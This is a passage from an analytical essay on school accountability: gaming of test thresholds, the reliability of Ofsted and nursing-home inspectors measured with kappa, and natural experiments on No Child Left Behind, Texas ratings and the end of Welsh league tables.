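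The spike returned in 2013, when the pass rate rose to 69 per cent. In *Good and bad news on the phonics screen (2013)*, Bishop drew a smooth curve through both years' results and concluded that the pass rate was about 6 per cent too high in each year. Bishop supports phonics teaching and welcomed the rise, but was disappointed that teachers' marking had made it harder to trust.

From 2014 the government withheld the pass mark until schools had finished the check. The mark was still 32, but the spike disappeared, according to the Department for Education's 2014 results. The pass rate nevertheless rose to 74 per cent. If the 2013 figure was about six points too high and the 2014 figure was accurate, the true rise was closer to eleven points than five. Gaming had inflated the earlier pass rates, so ending it may have hidden part of the improvement.

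Bishop had predicted that teachers could reasonably guess the withheld pass mark would stay at 32, because the department wants results to be comparable from year to year. Schools Week later reported another steep rise around the pass mark, though milder than in the first two years. Withholding the mark had probably removed much of the distortion but not all of it, and teachers were still marking their own pupils.

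The Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment* records that the pass mark stayed at 32 until 2026, when it fell to 31. Before that year's check, Tes (2026) had told schools that 32 was "not likely to change". If marks in 2026 bunched at 32, teachers were probably still aiming at the pass mark they expected. If the distribution was smooth, keeping the pass mark secret had worked better than Bishop feared.

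Even a smooth curve would not prove that the marking was accurate, because a teacher who doesn't know the pass mark can still mark every child generously. The share of children with full marks rose from 11 per cent in 2013 to 15 per cent in 2014, which could be due to generous marking or better teaching. Only an outside marker, or a second check of the same children, could show which.

### Choosing which pupils count

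A school can raise its average without altering any answers if its weakest pupils miss the test. The economist David Figlio studied this in Florida by comparing pupils who were suspended over the same incident. Schools generally gave the lower-scoring pupil the longer suspension, but the difference in length grew around the time of the tests, and only in grades that took them. Because both pupils were involved in the same incident, the seriousness of the offence could not easily explain the difference. The comparison covers only pupils who had been suspended.

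Other schools changed how they classified pupils. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies, including one by Julie Cullen and Randall Reback, in which schools under test-based accountability placed more pupils in special education, where scores often did not count towards the school's result. Such an increase is harder to interpret than a suspension, because pressure to raise scores may also lead a school to notice a disability it had overlooked. Researchers can see that classifications rose when the rules changed, but they can't tell from the totals which children needed the help.

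No Child Left Behind's 95 per cent participation rule and its separate count of disabled pupils reduced the reward for suspending pupils or placing them in special education. The Florida suspensions and the studies of special education mostly predate these rules, so they show why Congress wanted the rules but not how well they worked. A pupil who has left the school altogether still does not lower its participation rate, and schools in England exploit the same weakness when they off-roll pupils. To detect this, somebody has to follow pupils after they leave and ask why they went.

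Counting more pupils' scores can also encourage falsification. In Chicago, when the share of a class whose scores counted rose by 10 percentage points, the likelihood of cheating rose by roughly 20 per cent. In the classes where cheating occurred, staff were less likely to alter the answer sheets of pupils whose scores did not count. A regulator who blocks one form of gaming should therefore expect some organisations to try another, and should make the marking more secure at the same time.

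### Attention to pupils near the pass mark

A proficiency rate counts a pupil who barely passes the same as one who passes easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a school has 100 pupils and the pass mark is 60. If it raises ten pupils from 58 to 60, its proficiency rate rises by ten percentage points and its average score by 0.2 points. If it instead raises ten pupils from 30 to 50, its average score rises by two points but its proficiency rate doesn't change.

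Some teachers were told to focus on pupils who were close to passing. Slides on *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2012) quote a press account of staff preparing for the tests: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." They also crossed off those who would pass if they took the test the next day, which left the pupils in between.

Neal and Schanzenbach examined whether this changed what children learned by comparing fifth-graders in Chicago tested after No Child Left Behind arrived with similar pupils tested before it. They did the same for pupils affected by the city's own 1996 reform. Scores rose for pupils in the middle of the ability range. The lowest-achieving pupils did no better in reading or maths, and the evidence of gains at the top was mixed. They concluded that the choice of pass mark determines how teachers divide their time between pupils of different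 abilities.

This is real learning for the pupils in the middle, and some people would not call it gaming. It becomes gaming when outsiders read a rising pass rate as a sign that the school is improving for everyone. Test scores also can't show what happened in the classroom. We would expect gains in the middle if teachers moved their attention there, but the gains could also appear if new textbooks or lessons happened to suit those pupils best. The two Chicago reforms, six years apart, make a coincidence less likely.

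Withholding the pass mark does little here, because teachers can tell which children are borderline without knowing the exact number. A better remedy is to drop the single pass mark and reward improvement at every level. FFT Education Datalab, an English research group, suggests this in a discussion of the phonics check, which the government wants 90 per cent of six-year-olds to pass. In 2024, 80 per cent did. The next 10 per cent scored between 14 and 31, so schools could not reach the government's goal just by helping a few borderline children. Yet a school under pressure to raise its pass rate would naturally start with those who scored 31. Of the children who scored 31 in 2023, 92 per cent passed the following year, compared with 55 per cent of those who scored 14, so the extra attention would go first to the children who needed it least.

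Judging a school by its average mark removes the extra reward for getting a borderline pupil over the threshold, though the school may then concentrate on whichever pupils are easiest to improve. An average may also be unsuitable for a regulator. If a minimum level of safety matters, a high average cannot make up for one organisation, or one part of an organisation, that falls below it.

### Narrowing what is taught

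A teacher can follow every rule, include every pupil and still produce misleading results by teaching mainly what the test covers. The usual way to detect this is to compare pupils' progress on the high-stakes test with their progress on a low-stakes one. Pupils who have become better at mathematics should improve on both, so improvement mostly on the high-stakes test suggests that they have learned the patterns of that test.

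Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron made this comparison in Kentucky in the 1990s, when the state rewarded and punished schools according to its own test. They used the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test that samples pupils and had no consequences for their schools. Gains in mathematics were roughly four times as large on the state's test as on the national one. In fourth-grade reading, scores on the state's test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while Kentucky's scores on the national test barely changed.

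Some of that difference may be legitimate, because Kentucky wanted schools to teach its own curriculum and the national test did not cover exactly the same material. But it is hard to believe that children's reading improved so much in ways that another reading test could not detect. Jacob and Levitt also cite research, by Stephen Klein and colleagues among others, on teaching to the test and shifts away from untested subjects.

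A second test with no stakes is a good check on inflated gains, but only while nobody attaches consequences to it. It also can't detect the loss of anything that neither test measures, such as curiosity or the ability to sustain an argument. If schools cut music to make time for reading, scores on both reading tests may rise by similar amounts.

English secondary schools also narrowed their teaching by choosing qualifications for their value in the published league tables. The tables ranked schools by the share of pupils with five good passes in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, or in qualifications that officials treated as equivalent. One vocational course, the intermediate GNVQ, counted as four GCSEs, so a school could gain more from it than from several academic subjects, whatever the pupil would later need. By the government's count, entries for equivalent qualifications rose from about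 15,000 in 2004 to 575,000 in 2010.

Some pupils surely did better on these courses than they would have done in history or French, and the entry figures alone do not show which pupils those were and which ones schools steered there for the points. The economist Alison Wolf's 2011 review of vocational education nevertheless concluded that the tables had given schools a reason to offer courses of little value to pupils. Ministers responded by cutting the number of equivalents that counted from more than 3,000 to 125 and capping each at the value of one GCSE from 2014.

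This removed the most generous equivalences, but many schools soon began entering pupils for the European Computer Driving Licence, a certificate in basic computer skills that still counted in the performance tables and took little time to teach. Entries grew rapidly until the government removed it from the 2018 tables. Officials who decide what counts as equivalent have to keep judging whether each course deserves its points, and schools have a strong incentive to find the next mistake before the officials do.

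## Tests of whether inspectors agree

The usual worry about inspection is that the verdict depends on which inspector comes. To check this, researchers have two inspectors independently grade the same lesson, school or pile of exercise books, then compare the grades.

Counting how often the two agree can make inspectors look better than they are. Suppose two inspectors ignore the evidence and each pass 90 per cent of schools at random. They will both pass 81 per cent and both fail 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent of schools without having learned anything about them. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

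kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two careless inspectors have a kappa of 0, and a pair who always agree have a kappa of 1. Researchers commonly call a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial". These labels come from general statistics and were not designed for judgments that can affect a head teacher's job.

### Two inspectors in one school

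An early Ofsted test, published by Matthews and colleagues in 1998, compared 173 pairs of inspectors who had watched the same lessons. The correlation between their grades was 0.81, but kappa was only 0.53 (Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims, *Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?*, 2023). Correlation stays high if one inspector is always a grade harsher than the other, whereas kappa in its basic form counts only exact matches as agreement. In Ofsted's research from 1996, pairs gave the same lesson different grades in 33 per cent of cases, according to *Requires Improvement* (2019), a critique of Ofsted by the think tank EDSK.

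A lesson grade was only one part of a school's result. Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) compared the decisions of two inspectors who separately judged a whole school on the same day. These were "short inspections", one-day visits to schools that Ofsted had previously graded good. An inspector could confirm that the school was still good or ask for a full inspection, either because the school might now be outstanding or because there was too little evidence that it was still good. The table shows what the pairs decided in 24 schools.

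| Lead inspector's decision | Second inspector: still good | Second inspector: more evidence needed | Second inspector: possibly outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still good | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| More evidence needed | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Possibly outstanding | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pairs agreed in 22 schools, or 91.7 per cent. The lead inspectors chose the three outcomes 14, 8 and 2 times, and the second inspectors 13, 9 and 2 times. Chance agreement is therefore

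(14 × 13 + 8 × 9 + 2 × 2) / 24² = 258 / 576 = 0.448

and kappa is (0.917 − 0.448) / (1 − 0.448), or about 0.85. Ofsted reported 0.795, because it used a weighted version of kappa that penalises a disagreement more when the two decisions are further apart.

The weighting matters because of one school, where the inspectors had the most serious disagreement in the study. Both wanted a full inspection, but the lead thought the school might be outstanding and the second inspector was not sure it was still good, even though they had heard the same leaders describe it in the same room. A simpler test, based only on whether each inspector wanted a full inspection, would have counted this as agreement, giving 23 matches out of 24 and a kappa of 0.92.

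Twenty-four schools is a small sample. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for 22 out of 24 runs from about 73 to 99 per cent. If chance agreement stays at 0.448, the interval for kappa runs from about 0.51 to 0.98, so the true kappa might be no higher than the one from the 1990s.

The sample was also narrow. Ofsted wanted about 80 schools but arranged 54 paired inspections. Heads opted out of eight, Ofsted's regional offices cancelled 17, often because they had no second inspector to spare, and three schools were too large. Ofsted then dropped two of the remaining 26, one because the lead inspector had briefed the second beforehand and one because a possible child safety problem cut the test short. All the schools were primaries with 250 to 500 pupils and a previous grade of good, and all the inspectors were permanent Ofsted staff, although freelancers also carry out many inspections.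 We can infer little from this sample about large secondary schools already in trouble, where a wrong verdict would do more damage.

The two inspectors in each pair were not fully independent either. They attended the opening meeting with the headteacher together, and only the lead inspector asked questions. In one of the four inspections that outside observers watched, the two inspectors discussed whether to ask for a full inspection before they decided. Ofsted itself warned against generalising from the results.

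Still, some of the details are encouraging. In one school, the second inspector heard the chair of governors give unconvincing answers about child safety and, at 10.15 that morning, would have asked for a full inspection. The lead inspector was touring the school and did not hear about this. Pupils later told the lead about bullying, and after making separate enquiries the lead reached the same decision. Because the two inspectors found the problem by different routes, their agreement is better evidence than if both had reacted to the same conversation.

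### Lessons and exercise books

In 2019 Ofsted tested two of the activities that make up an inspection. For *How valid and reliable is the use of lesson observation* (2019), ten permanent inspectors and four Ofsted researchers watched lessons in pairs in 22 schools and 15 colleges, making 346 paired observations. They scored each lesson from 1 to 5 on 18 points, such as whether the content was demanding enough, and gave overall scores for curriculum, teaching and behaviour. Ofsted had decided that a kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) above 0.6 would be a good result. Kappa for the overall scores was 0.60 to 0.63 in schools and 0.27 to 0.30 in colleges.

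Ofsted's *Inter-rater reliability statistics from individual lesson visits by HMI and non-HMI pairs* (2019) breaks these results down by who was watching.

| Pair and setting | Curriculum | Teaching | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inspectors, schools | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Inspector and researcher, schools | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Two inspectors, colleges | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Inspector and researcher, colleges | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

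In schools, pairs of inspectors agreed more than mixed pairs did, which Ofsted took as a sign that experience helps. In colleges, however, pairs of inspectors agreed less than mixed pairs. That comparison is uncertain because the mixed pairs watched only about 20 college lessons, but the low agreement between inspectors was measured over about 70. Ofsted's explanation is that colleges vary too much. Good behaviour in a practical class on perming hair looks different from good behaviour in A-level French, and inspectors had no shared idea of either. Experience may produce agreement only where a profession already agrees on what good work looks like, which would be a problem for inspectors of something as new as frontier AI.

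Agreement was weaker for exercise books. For Ofsted's *Workbook scrutiny* (2019), nine permanent inspectors spent a day in an Ofsted office grading pupils' books from three schools on four points. Agreement was moderate on three points and just short of moderate on the fourth. For secondary books, it was moderate on only one point. Some inspectors said they needed definitions of words like "some" and "considerable" in the grade descriptions. Ofsted announced that inspectors could use the method "reliably", although the agreement scores were below the 0.6 it had treated as a good result for lessons in a report published the same month.

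The test was artificial, since inspectors on a real visit can ask a teacher what the work was for. But a real visit can also be harder because the inspector might not be a specialist in the subject, as a critic in Schools Week reminded head teachers. Ofsted thought a lack of subject knowledge probably explained the lower agreement on secondary books.

Better training would help inspectors agree, but perhaps not enough. CEM's *Classroom observation* describes a large American project, Measures of Effective Teaching, whose observers had special training and had to pass a test. The reliability of its observation methods still ranged from 0.24 to 0.68. On Ofsted's grading scale, this means that if one observer rated a lesson outstanding, there was a 51 to 78 per cent chance that a second would grade it differently. Ofsted has since stopped grading individual lessons. The economist John Jerrim,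 quoted in Tes' *Ofsted inspections of teaching quality ‘could risk discrepancies’*, doubts that small teams on short visits can judge teaching consistently by observing lessons.

### Harsher and more lenient inspectors

Inspectors in these tests knew that Ofsted was checking them. Bokhove and colleagues avoided this by using the published results of 35,751 real inspections, led by 1,376 inspectors between September 2011 and August 2019. These were 81 per cent of all school inspections in the period. At the time, schools received one of four overall grades, from "outstanding" down to "inadequate".

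The largest difference was between permanent inspectors and freelancers, many of whom also work in schools. In primary schools, permanent inspectors gave the lowest grade, "inadequate", in 9 per cent of inspections and freelancers in 4 per cent. Permanent inspectors judged 47 per cent of primaries good, compared with 60 per cent for freelancers. After Bokhove and colleagues allowed for differences between the schools, the odds of a lower grade under a permanent inspector were still about 50 per cent higher in primary schools and about 30 per cent higher in secondary schools, though the secondary estimate varied more with the choice of statistical model.

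The gap between male and female lead inspectors was smaller. In primary schools, women put 36.4 per cent of schools in the bottom two grades, compared with 33.1 per cent for men, and gave 5.9 per cent the lowest grade, compared with 4.5 per cent for men. This difference remained after the same adjustments. In secondary schools, the adjusted results showed no clear difference between men and women. The lead inspector's experience made no clear difference in either kind of school.

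Bokhove and colleagues also combined these characteristics, predicting the grades that primary schools would receive from a permanent female inspector with one colleague and from a male freelancer working alone. The first would give the lowest grade to 9.0 per cent of schools and the second to 4.5 per cent. If both visited the same 1,000 schools, they would disagree about the lowest grade in at least 45 of them. They could disagree in many more, because the 45 schools that the second inspector failed might not be among the 90 that the first failed.

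These figures could arise even if no inspector made a mistake, because Ofsted does not assign inspectors at random. It sends permanent staff more often to schools with weak results or a previous failing grade. Bokhove and colleagues adjusted for exam results, the last grade, absence, poverty and other factors, but they could not see everything Ofsted knew. If Ofsted tended to send permanent inspectors after worrying complaints, for example, those inspectors would look harsh for finding the problems described. This explanation is less convincing for the gap between male and female inspectors, because men and women inspected similar schools.

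Even a real difference in harshness would not show which inspectors were right. The freelancers may have missed failing schools, or the permanent staff may have raised false alarms. Freelancers who run schools may understand the pressures better, or they may go easy on their peers.

Ofsted could learn more by assigning some inspectors at random among suitable schools. Any remaining difference between the groups must then come from the inspectors, and no school would need a second visit. Ofsted could also let outsiders study its existing records. Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims asked Parliament's education committee for this access in *A response to Ofsted’s work with schools inquiry*, including data on how Ofsted assigns inspectors and whether those inspectors have led a challenging school. They also argued that some inconsistency between "outstanding" and "good" may be tolerable, but that the lowest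 grade has to be highly reliable because the head is likely to lose their job. Some of the clearest differences they found between inspectors were in giving that lowest grade.

### Agreeing is not the same as being right

Ofsted defends some disagreement between inspectors by arguing that a "perfectly" reliable inspection system "would not be looking at the right things" (Finch, 2019). In *The nuance of reliability studies*, Finch, writing as Ofsted's head of strategic evaluation, imagined an inspection made up of a standard list of yes-or-no questions. Two teams would probably agree more often, but few people would think the answers captured the quality of a school.

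That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it does not show that inspections with moderate agreement measure the right things. Inspectors can disagree because a school is complicated, or because one of them is careless. EDSK complained in 2019 that Ofsted had published no research in more than 25 years supporting the claim that its grades accurately reflect the quality of education. Ofsted had nearly conceded the point in 2017, when it wrote that its good results on agreement would be "largely irrelevant" if what inspectors look at has little to do with school quality.

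High agreement may also mean that inspectors make the same mistakes. The hypothetical inspectors in the earlier comparison with a metric catch 70 per cent of unsafe organisations and wrongly flag 15 per cent of safe ones, in a population where a tenth of organisations are unsafe. If two of them visit the same organisations and their errors are independent, they will agree 73 per cent of the time, but kappa will be only 0.17. Ofsted's pairs of school inspectors mostly agreed far more closely than that. Either real inspectors make fewer errors than the hypothetical ones or they tend to make the same errors, and we cannot determine which from a paired test.

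The lesson study showed a hint of shared error. Scores for curriculum and teaching rose and fell together so closely that statistical analysis could barely separate them. Ofsted suspected a "halo effect", in which a strong impression of the teaching coloured the view of the curriculum. Two inspectors with the same bias will agree with each other even when both are wrong. The separate grades on the new report cards could have the same problem. A school that gets the same grade in every area may be equally good at everything, or the team may have formed one impression and applied it to every area.

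Inspectors did score behaviour separately from teaching, and they often saw orderly classes that were poorly taught. A regulator should want more of this separate scoring, because an inspector who treats good manners as evidence of good work is easy to fool.

### Preparing for the visit

Schools can game an inspection as well as a test, by staging better lessons than usual. In *Research commentary*, Muijs (2019), writing as Ofsted's deputy director for research, said that Ofsted had stopped grading lessons partly because of the unintended consequences, and that it did not want teachers to go back to staging "Ofsted lessons" for visitors. Paired tests cannot detect this, because both inspectors see the same staged lesson and may agree perfectly about teaching that pupils never normally get.

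Ofsted faced the same problem when it designed its 2017 study. It considered sending the second inspector on a different day, but rejected the idea partly because the school would by then have rehearsed its answers. This was sensible, but it meant the study could not measure how much a verdict depends on the day. It also suggests that Ofsted expected the practice a school gets from one inspection to change what the next inspector sees.

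There is much less evidence on how much preparation distorts inspection grades than on altered answer sheets. Chicago's test records held every answer a child gave, but a staged lesson leaves no such record. So the fact that researchers have caught less gaming of inspections doesn't show that inspections are gamed less. Schools can stage less when they get short notice and when inspectors choose which staff and pupils to meet, as they now do. But a school can still keep its paperwork ready at all times, which may improve its records more than its teaching.

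Freelance inspectors who run schools could give their own schools another advantage, since they know what their colleagues look for. Comparing grades would not show whether this happens, because schools with an inspector on the staff might also do better if the training made the inspector a better head or if Ofsted recruits from good schools. Researchers would need to follow the same schools from before the inspector's appointment and check whether exam results improved along with the grades. If only the grades improved, inside knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

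### Thirty-one standards against five hundred rules

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, found evidence that giving inspectors more precise instructions can make them disagree more. They compared nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States and had expected the American system to be more reliable.

From 1987, Australia judged nursing homes against 31 broad standards, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal rules by 1986. Most American inspectors also had to check state rules, which brought the total to over a thousand.

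Braithwaite and Braithwaite tested the Australian standards in 50 homes. An experienced nurse inspected each home alongside the government's team of two or three, without discussing the standards with them. The nurse and the team then each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. Their total scores for each home had a correlation of 0.93, which rose to 0.96 after they conferred. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, which nobody had expected inspectors to rate consistently, they gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes before conferring and 94 per cent afterwards.

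The American studies tested whether two teams cited a home for the same violations. In a Wisconsin study of 20 homes, state and federal teams between them cited 437 deficiencies and agreed on 8 per cent. In Tennessee, the second team confirmed violations of 25 per cent of the rules that the first had cited. Agreement was higher in a third study, in which both teams were in the home at the same time and 58 per cent of the deficiencies appeared on both lists.

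These numbers exaggerate the contrast. The Australian figures include agreement that a home meets a standard, whereas the American ones cover only violations. Suppose two teams check 500 rules, each cites 20 violations, and ten appear on both lists. They agree on 480 of the 500 rules, or 96 per cent, but only a third of the 30 violations cited by either team appear on both lists. In Wisconsin, the federal team also came about a month later, by which time the home could have changed. The Australian study had weaknesses too. Just two nurses did all the independent ratings, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors in different states applied the standards differently.

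A comparison within the United States is fairer. Researchers in Wisconsin sent five two-person teams to rate nine homes on 11 criteria, and the reliability of the ratings was 0.78. American professionals could therefore agree about the quality of a nursing home when they had a short list. Their scores had no statistically significant relationship with the number of violations that government inspectors had recorded, so the official count was a poor guide to quality as the teams judged it.

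Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched 44 American inspections and saw why the long list failed. Nobody could keep hundreds of rules in mind, so inspectors cited a familiar few and forgot the rest. They often decided that something was wrong first and then searched for a rule to put it under, and they might find one, three or none depending on how hard they looked. Having more rules gave inspectors more discretion, since they could choose which to use. One team marked every dietary rule as met because the food problems were too serious to examine in the time available, and left those problems for a specialist. Two weeks later, the specialist found that the home had broken many of the dietary rules.

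Australian teams could go through all 31 standards, list the good and bad evidence on each, and notice where they had not collected enough. They then had to explain their ratings to the nursing home's managers, which made it harder to rate a standard without thinking. Industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards with the government, and 93 per cent of directors of nursing had taken a course on them. Broadly worded standards may work well only after people have spent a long time agreeing on what they mean.

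This complicates Kaplow's case for rules, in which precision makes the law easier to apply, because 500 precise rules may not be as easy to apply as a single speed limit. It also weakens Finch's suggestion that greater reliability usually means less validity, because the Australian standards covered the things residents cared about and inspectors still agreed on them. It does not count against a single fixed threshold, which gives an inspector no list to choose from. Inspection by an enormous checklist fares worst, and a nervous regulator could easily end up with one by adding a rule after every scandal.

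### What makes inspectors agree more

Using several inspectors probably makes ratings more reliable. In *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) asked hospital inspectors in England to rate ten short descriptions of services, then combined the inspectors' ratings to simulate teams. The simulated teams were more reliable than individuals. Real teams may gain less, because members hear each other's opinions and may defer to the most senior person. A team can recover some of the benefit by having everyone write down a rating before anyone speaks.

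Teams may also be more willing than lone inspectors to give low grades. Bokhove and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for differences between schools, a primary school had a 3.4 per cent chance of getting the lowest grade from a lone inspector and about a 6 per cent chance from a team of two to four. A lone inspector may hesitate to give a grade that could end a head teacher's career. Alternatively, Ofsted may have sent larger teams to schools where it already expected problems.

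Seeing varied evidence seems to help inspectors agree more than following the same route through a school does. In the 2017 study, pairs disagreed most after the opening meeting with the school's leaders and moved closer together during the day. One lead inspector suspected weak leadership because a deputy did most of the talking, then toured the school with the head and changed their mind. More time also helped. In the lesson study, kappa for behaviour was 0.55 when observers stayed for 10 to 20 minutes and 0.75 when they stayed longer. But more evidence does not guarantee agreement on an overall judgement. When observers in secondary schools combined several lessons into one score for a department, kappa for teaching fell from 0.57 to 0.46. Some inspectors thought they should average the lessons, while others wanted to form an overall view, so an inspectorate has to settle which method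 to use before the visit.

Training should reduce this sort of confusion. The lesson observers had one day of training and said they needed more. Their agreement was better in the afternoon than in the morning, although Ofsted had expected them to tire. This suggests that they were still learning the method. Worked examples would probably help more than longer definitions, since a trainee can compare real work with an example but would still have to guess what a word like "considerable" means in a definition.

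A second inspector can correct the first one's mistake, but the effect depends on what the second is allowed to do. The table shows results for the same invented inspectors judging 1,000 organisations, again assuming their errors are independent. As before, M and F are the losses from a miss and a false alarm, and the totals are in units of F.

| When the regulator acts | Unsafe organisations caught | False alarms | Cost if M = F | Cost if M = 10F | Cost if M = 100F |
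|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector raises a concern | 70 | 135 | 165 | 435 | 3,135 |
| Both of two inspectors raise a concern | 49 | 20 | 71 | 530 | 5,120 |
| Either of two inspectors raises a concern | 91 | 250 | 259 | 340 | 1,150 |

Requiring both inspectors to sign a bad verdict protects organisations from a harsh inspector, and it is the best rule here if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm. When misses do much more harm, it is the worst of the three rules, because either inspector can let an unsafe organisation through. A regulator that adds a second inspector only to confirm bad verdicts may therefore treat organisations more fairly but increase the risk to everyone else.

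Ofsted's short inspections avoided some of this conflict by splitting the decision in two. One inspector's doubt was normally enough to start a full inspection, but a school could receive a failing grade only after that inspection. In the 2017 study, both inspectors wanted more evidence about eight schools. The full inspections rated six of them below "good" and cleared the other two. They also confirmed that the two schools on which the pairs had disagreed were good. The full inspections were not an independent check, since the first inspectors' doubts had prompted them. But a false alarm at the first stage led only to a longer inspection, so an inspector could raise a doubt without much harm to the school.

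## Natural experiments on whether each design improves schools

Inspectors can agree about a school without helping its pupils. To find out whether inspection or test targets improve schools, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them. Comparing results before and after can mislead, because schools often fail after an unusually bad year and would have recovered anyway. Researchers can instead compare schools just either side of a cut-off. Schools that barely failed should be much like schools that barely passed, so the verdict is the likely cause of any later difference in their results. Researchers can also use a reform that reached one region but not another. They subtract the change in one region's results from the change in the other's, which removes the effect of anything that affected both, such as an easier exam. This works only if results in the two regions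 would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

### No Child Left Behind and mathematics

No Child Left Behind took effect in every state at once, so researchers had no untouched state to compare with the rest. But about half the states already published schools' results and could penalise weak schools. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, assumed that the law changed little in those states and much more in the others. They measured how far each group of states departed from its earlier trend. Their scores came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the low-stakes test that Koretz and Barron used in Kentucky. The estimate had two parts:

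effect by 2007 = immediate jump + 5 × extra growth per year

Using fourth-grade maths data from 39 states, Dee and Jacob found that the law had raised scores by 0.23 of a standard deviation in states with no earlier system, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to above about 59 per cent of pupils. The eighth-grade maths gain, from 38 states, was 0.10 and may have been due to chance. The estimate for fourth-grade reading, from 37 states, was smaller still and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reading scores had also moved too erratically before the law to give a reliable trend, so Dee and Jacob regard the effect on reading as uncertain.

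The maths gain looks like real learning, because fourth-graders improved in all five topics on the national test, by between 0.16 of a standard deviation in measurement and 0.26 in algebra. Narrow coaching would probably have helped in only some topics. Science scores did not clearly change, and Dee and Jacob could rule out a fall of more than about 0.1 of a standard deviation. That is reassuring, because 71 per cent of school districts in one survey had cut elementary teaching time in at least one subject to make room for reading and maths. Dee and Jacob did not test history, art or music.

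Dee and Jacob also found somewhat larger maths gains among the weakest fourth-graders than among the strongest. That seems to contradict Neal and Schanzenbach, who found that the lowest-achieving pupils in Chicago did no better. The difference may be partly because Illinois had introduced its own accountability system in 1992–93. Dee and Jacob therefore treated it almost entirely as a comparison state, and their estimate mostly describes what happened elsewhere. But Chicago was not unique, as they also cite a study from Washington State in which both the weakest and the strongest pupils did worse when their school faced sanctions.

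The main weakness is that the comparison states were under the law too. If the law also changed schools there, the estimate is too low. Some other change in the states without earlier systems could have made it too high, although Dee and Jacob found no matching shift in poverty, household income or preschool attendance. Jacob and Dee (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, also found that districts significantly increased their spending in response to the law, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra money rather than the threat of sanctions.

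### Two thresholds in Texas

In the 1990s Texas rated its high schools mainly by the share of tenth-graders who passed state exams in reading, writing and maths. The worst result for any large enough group of pupils set the school's rating. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed 25 per cent of each group to pass in 1995, and the requirement rose by five points a year to 50 per cent in 2000. A school where about 37 per cent of the weakest group were likely to pass was fairly safe in 1996, when it needed 30 per cent, but in danger by 1998, when it needed 40.

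In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues used this rising threshold to compare pupils who attended the same school in safe and dangerous years. They followed 887,713 pupils who started ninth grade between 1995 and 1999, using earnings records up to age 25. They also studied schools close to a higher rating, "Recognized", which required a pass rate of 70 to 80 per cent. The table gives the effects on pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade.

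| Outcome | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | up 4.7 percentage points | no clear change |
| Attended a four-year college | up 1.9 points | down 1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | up 1.3 points | down 0.7 points |
| Earnings at 25 | up $298 a year | down $748 a year |

Schools close to "Recognized" were smaller and had fewer poor pupils, so a few scores could decide their rating. Special-education pupils' scores did not count, and weak pupils in these schools became more than twice as likely to enter special education. They no longer had to pass the exam to graduate, and they completed fewer maths courses. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for the special-education placements, the harm disappeared.

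Schools at risk of the lowest rating were larger and had too many struggling pupils to reclassify, so they had to teach those pupils. The pupils completed more maths courses, including some beyond the level of the exam, and there is some evidence that the schools assigned more staff to remedial classes. The same kind of threshold therefore helped weak pupils where it was difficult to game, but harmed them where gaming was easy. A regulator choosing a threshold should ask how easily an organisation could cross it without improving.

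Deming and colleagues had to estimate which schools felt at risk. They checked their method on groups of pupils that were just too small to count towards the rating and found almost no effect, as expected. A more serious limit is that every school in the study was under the same rating system, so the comparison can show what happened when the pressure increased but not whether Texas pupils were better off than they would have been without ratings.

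### When Wales stopped publishing league tables

England and Wales both published secondary schools' exam results every year from 1992. In July 2001, just after that year's exams, the Welsh government announced that it would stop, while England continued. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English ones and compared the pupils who took their exams in 2000 and 2001 with those who took them from 2004 to 2008.

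The share of pupils with five good GCSEs rose from 49.8 to 54.6 per cent in the Welsh schools and from 46.4 to 54.7 per cent in the English ones. The effect of dropping the tables was therefore

(54.6 − 49.8) − (54.7 − 46.4) = 4.8 − 8.3 = −3.5 percentage points

After Burgess and colleagues adjusted for changes in pupils' earlier attainment, poverty and school spending, the figure was −3.4. The average Welsh pupil's results were also about two GCSE grades lower in total (0.09 of a standard deviation), such as a C instead of an A in one subject. Schools whose pupils had the lowest earlier attainment lost the most, at 7.3 percentage points, while schools in the top quarter showed no clear loss.

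Burgess and colleagues looked for gaming by comparing the published measure, five good GCSEs, with pupils' total points, which the tables did not use to rank schools. The two fell by similar amounts, which they took as a sign that English schools were not simply gaming the published figure. But the points total also included the vocational "equivalents" that English schools were adopting in large numbers. In 2006 these supplied 4.3 per cent of points for English pupils of middling ability, or roughly two points out of an average of about 45. That is about half of the 3.9-point gap Burgess and colleagues estimated for that year. The courses could explain that much only if Welsh pupils had taken none of them, and Welsh schools used them too. Burgess and colleagues lacked the Welsh figures needed to settle the matter.

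The other weakness is that the comparison rests on one reform in one country, at a time when Wales was gaining control of its own education policy. Something else about that transfer of control could have held schools back. Welsh primary schools, which had never had such tables, did not fall behind English ones in the same way, but this check is less reliable because the two countries assessed younger children differently.

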